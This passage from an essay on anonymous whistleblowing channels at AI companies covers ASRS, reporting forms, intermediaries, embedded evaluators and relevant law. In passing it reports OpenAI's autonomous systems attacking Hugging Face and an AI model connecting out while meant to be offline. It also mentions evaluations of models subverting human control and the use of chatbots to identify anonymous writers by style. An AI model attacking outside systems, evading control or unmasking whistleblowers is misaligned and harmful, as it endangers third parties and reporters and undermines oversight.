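An ASRS report is therefore confidential at first and becomes anonymous once NASA has returned the name. Before then, analysts can ask the reporter everything they need to know. A hotline that never learns the name can get answers only if the reporter returns to the inbox, and most anonymous reporters in NAVEX's data did not.

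NASA says that ASRS has never revealed a reporter's identity. Federal rules also bar the FAA from using the reports to punish people, so it could do little with a report even if it recognised the pilot's writing. The exceptions are reports about accidents or crimes, which NASA refers to the authorities with the identifying details intact. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if they meet certain other conditions.

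ASRS was not designed to hide writing style. Its public database includes an analyst's short synopsis and the reporter's own account, largely in the original words. Pilots have still been fairly safe from identification because there are many of them and most have published little. The risk is greater for a pilot who has a popular blog or whose airline compares the account with staff email.

The programme has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, or more than 8,000 in an average month. Replacing an event's exact date with its month therefore hides it among thousands of others. At an AI company, the same change would hide a test run only among the other tests that the same few people ran that month.

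NASA warns that the ASRS database can't show how often a type of event occurs. People choose whether to report, nobody has verified most of the accounts, and a rise in reports may reflect more reporting rather than more events. Protection from penalties gives pilots an added reason to report rule violations, so these are probably over-represented. ASRS analysts can't process every report in full, so the public database contains only some of them. The system is good at finding hazards that nobody knew about, which is what an AI company would mostly want from its own channel.

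### Forms, intermediaries and two-way inboxes

A fixed form removes nearly all style cues, because the reporter only selects answers. For the incident report, the form might have fields for what kind of system was involved, whether it was meant to be offline, how many times it connected, and whether the reporter saw the evidence directly. Conference forms may already remove some style cues, since the names Claude Fable 5.2 gave for peer reviewers were less often right when its explanation mentioned layout.

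A combination of answers can still identify someone. Eight questions with four options each allow 65,536 sets of answers, more than enough to single out one person in a company of 2,000. The risk is greatest when the form asks about the reporter's office, job and seniority. A designer can leave those questions out, but if the form asks which test was involved, the access logs will still narrow the search to the six people who opened the results.

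The main drawback of a fixed form is that it can list only hazards someone has already imagined. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few forms written two years earlier would have listed that hazard. The usual remedy is a field marked "other", where reporters write in their own words and could again reveal their style.

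An independent intermediary can accept a report about something unexpected. It reads the engineer's 600 words, asks questions, and writes a new account in its own style, and the company never receives the original. The intermediary may also recognise that the sentence about Priya's configuration would identify the writer, which an engineer rewriting the report alone might miss.

The reporter has to trust the intermediary to keep the original safe, to resist pressure from the company, which may be paying it, and to understand the subject. A general hotline vendor might not know that checkpoint 41b matters and could leave it out. A specialist would know, but AI safety is a small field and the specialist may recognise the writer. A court could also order the intermediary to hand over what it has stored, which is a good reason to delete the original as soon as the new account is finished.

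A two-way anonymous inbox keeps the detail, but the recipient reads everything the reporter writes.

| Measure | Who sees the reporter's prose | What can still identify the reporter | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | Nobody, without a text box | Unusual combinations of answers | Misses hazards its designer didn't foresee |
| Intermediary that rewrites | The intermediary | Facts it passes on | Needs trust and technical knowledge |
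| Two-way inbox | The company or its hotline vendor | Style and facts in every message | Exposure grows with each reply |

An operator can combine these measures. The company sends its questions to an intermediary, which puts them to the reporter through the inbox and passes on only the answers. If an investigator asks which server the model reached, the company needs only an address. Many follow-up questions could also offer fixed choices, such as "once", "twice" or "more often". This takes longer than direct contact, so it suits an investigation lasting weeks better than a case where a system is still attacking someone.

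### Evaluators embedded in AI companies

Outside evaluators now work inside some AI companies, and they might seem well placed to act as intermediaries because they understand the technology and have a different employer. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Сизов (2026) writes in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six METR evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

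An Anthropic engineer can therefore tell METR about a worrying test. But a conversation with an evaluator at the next desk is at best confidential, not anonymous, and the announcement describes risk assessment rather than a service for anonymous reporters. The evaluators also use laptops that Anthropic supplies, so an engineer would be wise to ask who can read the messages on them.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can redact only predefined categories of information, but that it decides what falls within them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was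 free to disclose this. An employee who wants the public to learn about a hazard therefore can't count on METR being able to publish the details.

OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI released on 16 November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control. According to MPR News, this team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and isn't on a pre-approved list. An engineer who isn't on the list therefore can't count on raising a concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

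Employees on the list could also be identified by the content of what they tell Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a term under which Apollo can't publish information from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. To get an attestation, Apollo has to put the claim to OpenAI. If only three people on the list knew about Tuesday's run, the request would narrow the source to those three, however Apollo worded it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

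Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can bypass management and raise concerns directly with the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. But this route is for Transluce's own disagreements over access, redactions and other conditions, and the terms don't mention concerns from staff. The pilot also lasts only six weeks.

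So staff may talk to some of these evaluators, but the published terms don't mention an anonymous channel. Recent events may also make OpenAI's staff wary of talking to them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, told the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work with outside experts as they used to. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three are parties to the dispute, but employees may be too frightened to speak even before it is clear who is right.

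The evaluator's independence is another difficulty. A month before METR's access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR depends too much on access that Anthropic can withdraw. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Those ties may help an evaluator win an engineer's trust, but they also make the evaluator more likely to recognise who wrote an unsigned report.

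EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Governments that do so could also require a confidential route for staff to raise concerns, with a ban on telling the company who used it.

### What the law says about unmasking a reporter

Whistleblower laws mostly regulate what a recipient may disclose and what an employer may do to a reporter. They seldom address attempts to identify the reporter.

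Article 16 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive forbids the people who handle a report from disclosing the reporter's identity to anyone beyond authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent. The ban also covers any information from which someone could deduce that identity, and OpenAI's promise to its EU staff follows this wording. If the ban covers writing style, a compliance officer who forwards a reporter's exact words to a team that would recognise them may break the rule, and a paraphrase would be safer. National law can still require disclosure in an investigation or court case, usually with a warning to the reporter.

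The directive requires penalties for people who breach the duty not to disclose a reporter's identity. But a compliance officer who privately asks a chatbot who wrote a report has not clearly disclosed the identity to anyone. Sending the text to an outside chatbot might be a breach, depending on the company's contract with the provider. A manager who finds a leaked copy may fall outside the duty. Member states can also decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. If a company accepts one and someone later identifies the reporter, the directive protects the reporter against retaliation on the same conditions as any other reporter.

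California's SB 53 requires an anonymous process and prohibits retaliation, but it does not expressly ban trying to identify a reporter. It also widens the readership by requiring large developers to share the disclosures, and the company's responses, with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those whom a report accuses. A company could circulate a paraphrase of the disclosures and still comply.

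A covered employee who sues under SB 53 must show that the disclosure contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't help a reporter who can't show that anyone had identified them.

In one American case, Anthony Menendez, an employee of the oil services company Halliburton, reported accounting concerns confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission. When the commission told Halliburton to preserve certain documents, the company inferred that Menendez was the source and identified him to his colleagues in an email. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that this disclosure was illegal retaliation. The retaliation was the disclosure rather than the inference, which Halliburton had based on content, not writing style.

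In Britain, section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for de-identifying it. If the employer removed the name from a report, it could consent to its own search. If the reporter never gave a name, the report may not count as de-identified data. The offence would more naturally apply to an outsider who worked out who wrote a leaked survey comment.

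The Barclays penalties show that regulators can punish an attempt to identify a reporter even where no such offence exists, but those penalties relied on conduct rules for senior bankers, and AI executives have no equivalent. A company could ban attempts to identify anonymous reporters by any means, including style analysis, and include the ban in its contracts with hotline vendors and evaluators. The ban would be easiest to enforce against people who search company systems, because those searches leave records, and hardest to enforce against a manager who uses a chatbot on a personal phone. A channel that gives the manager only a paraphrase of the report does not rely on enforcement.
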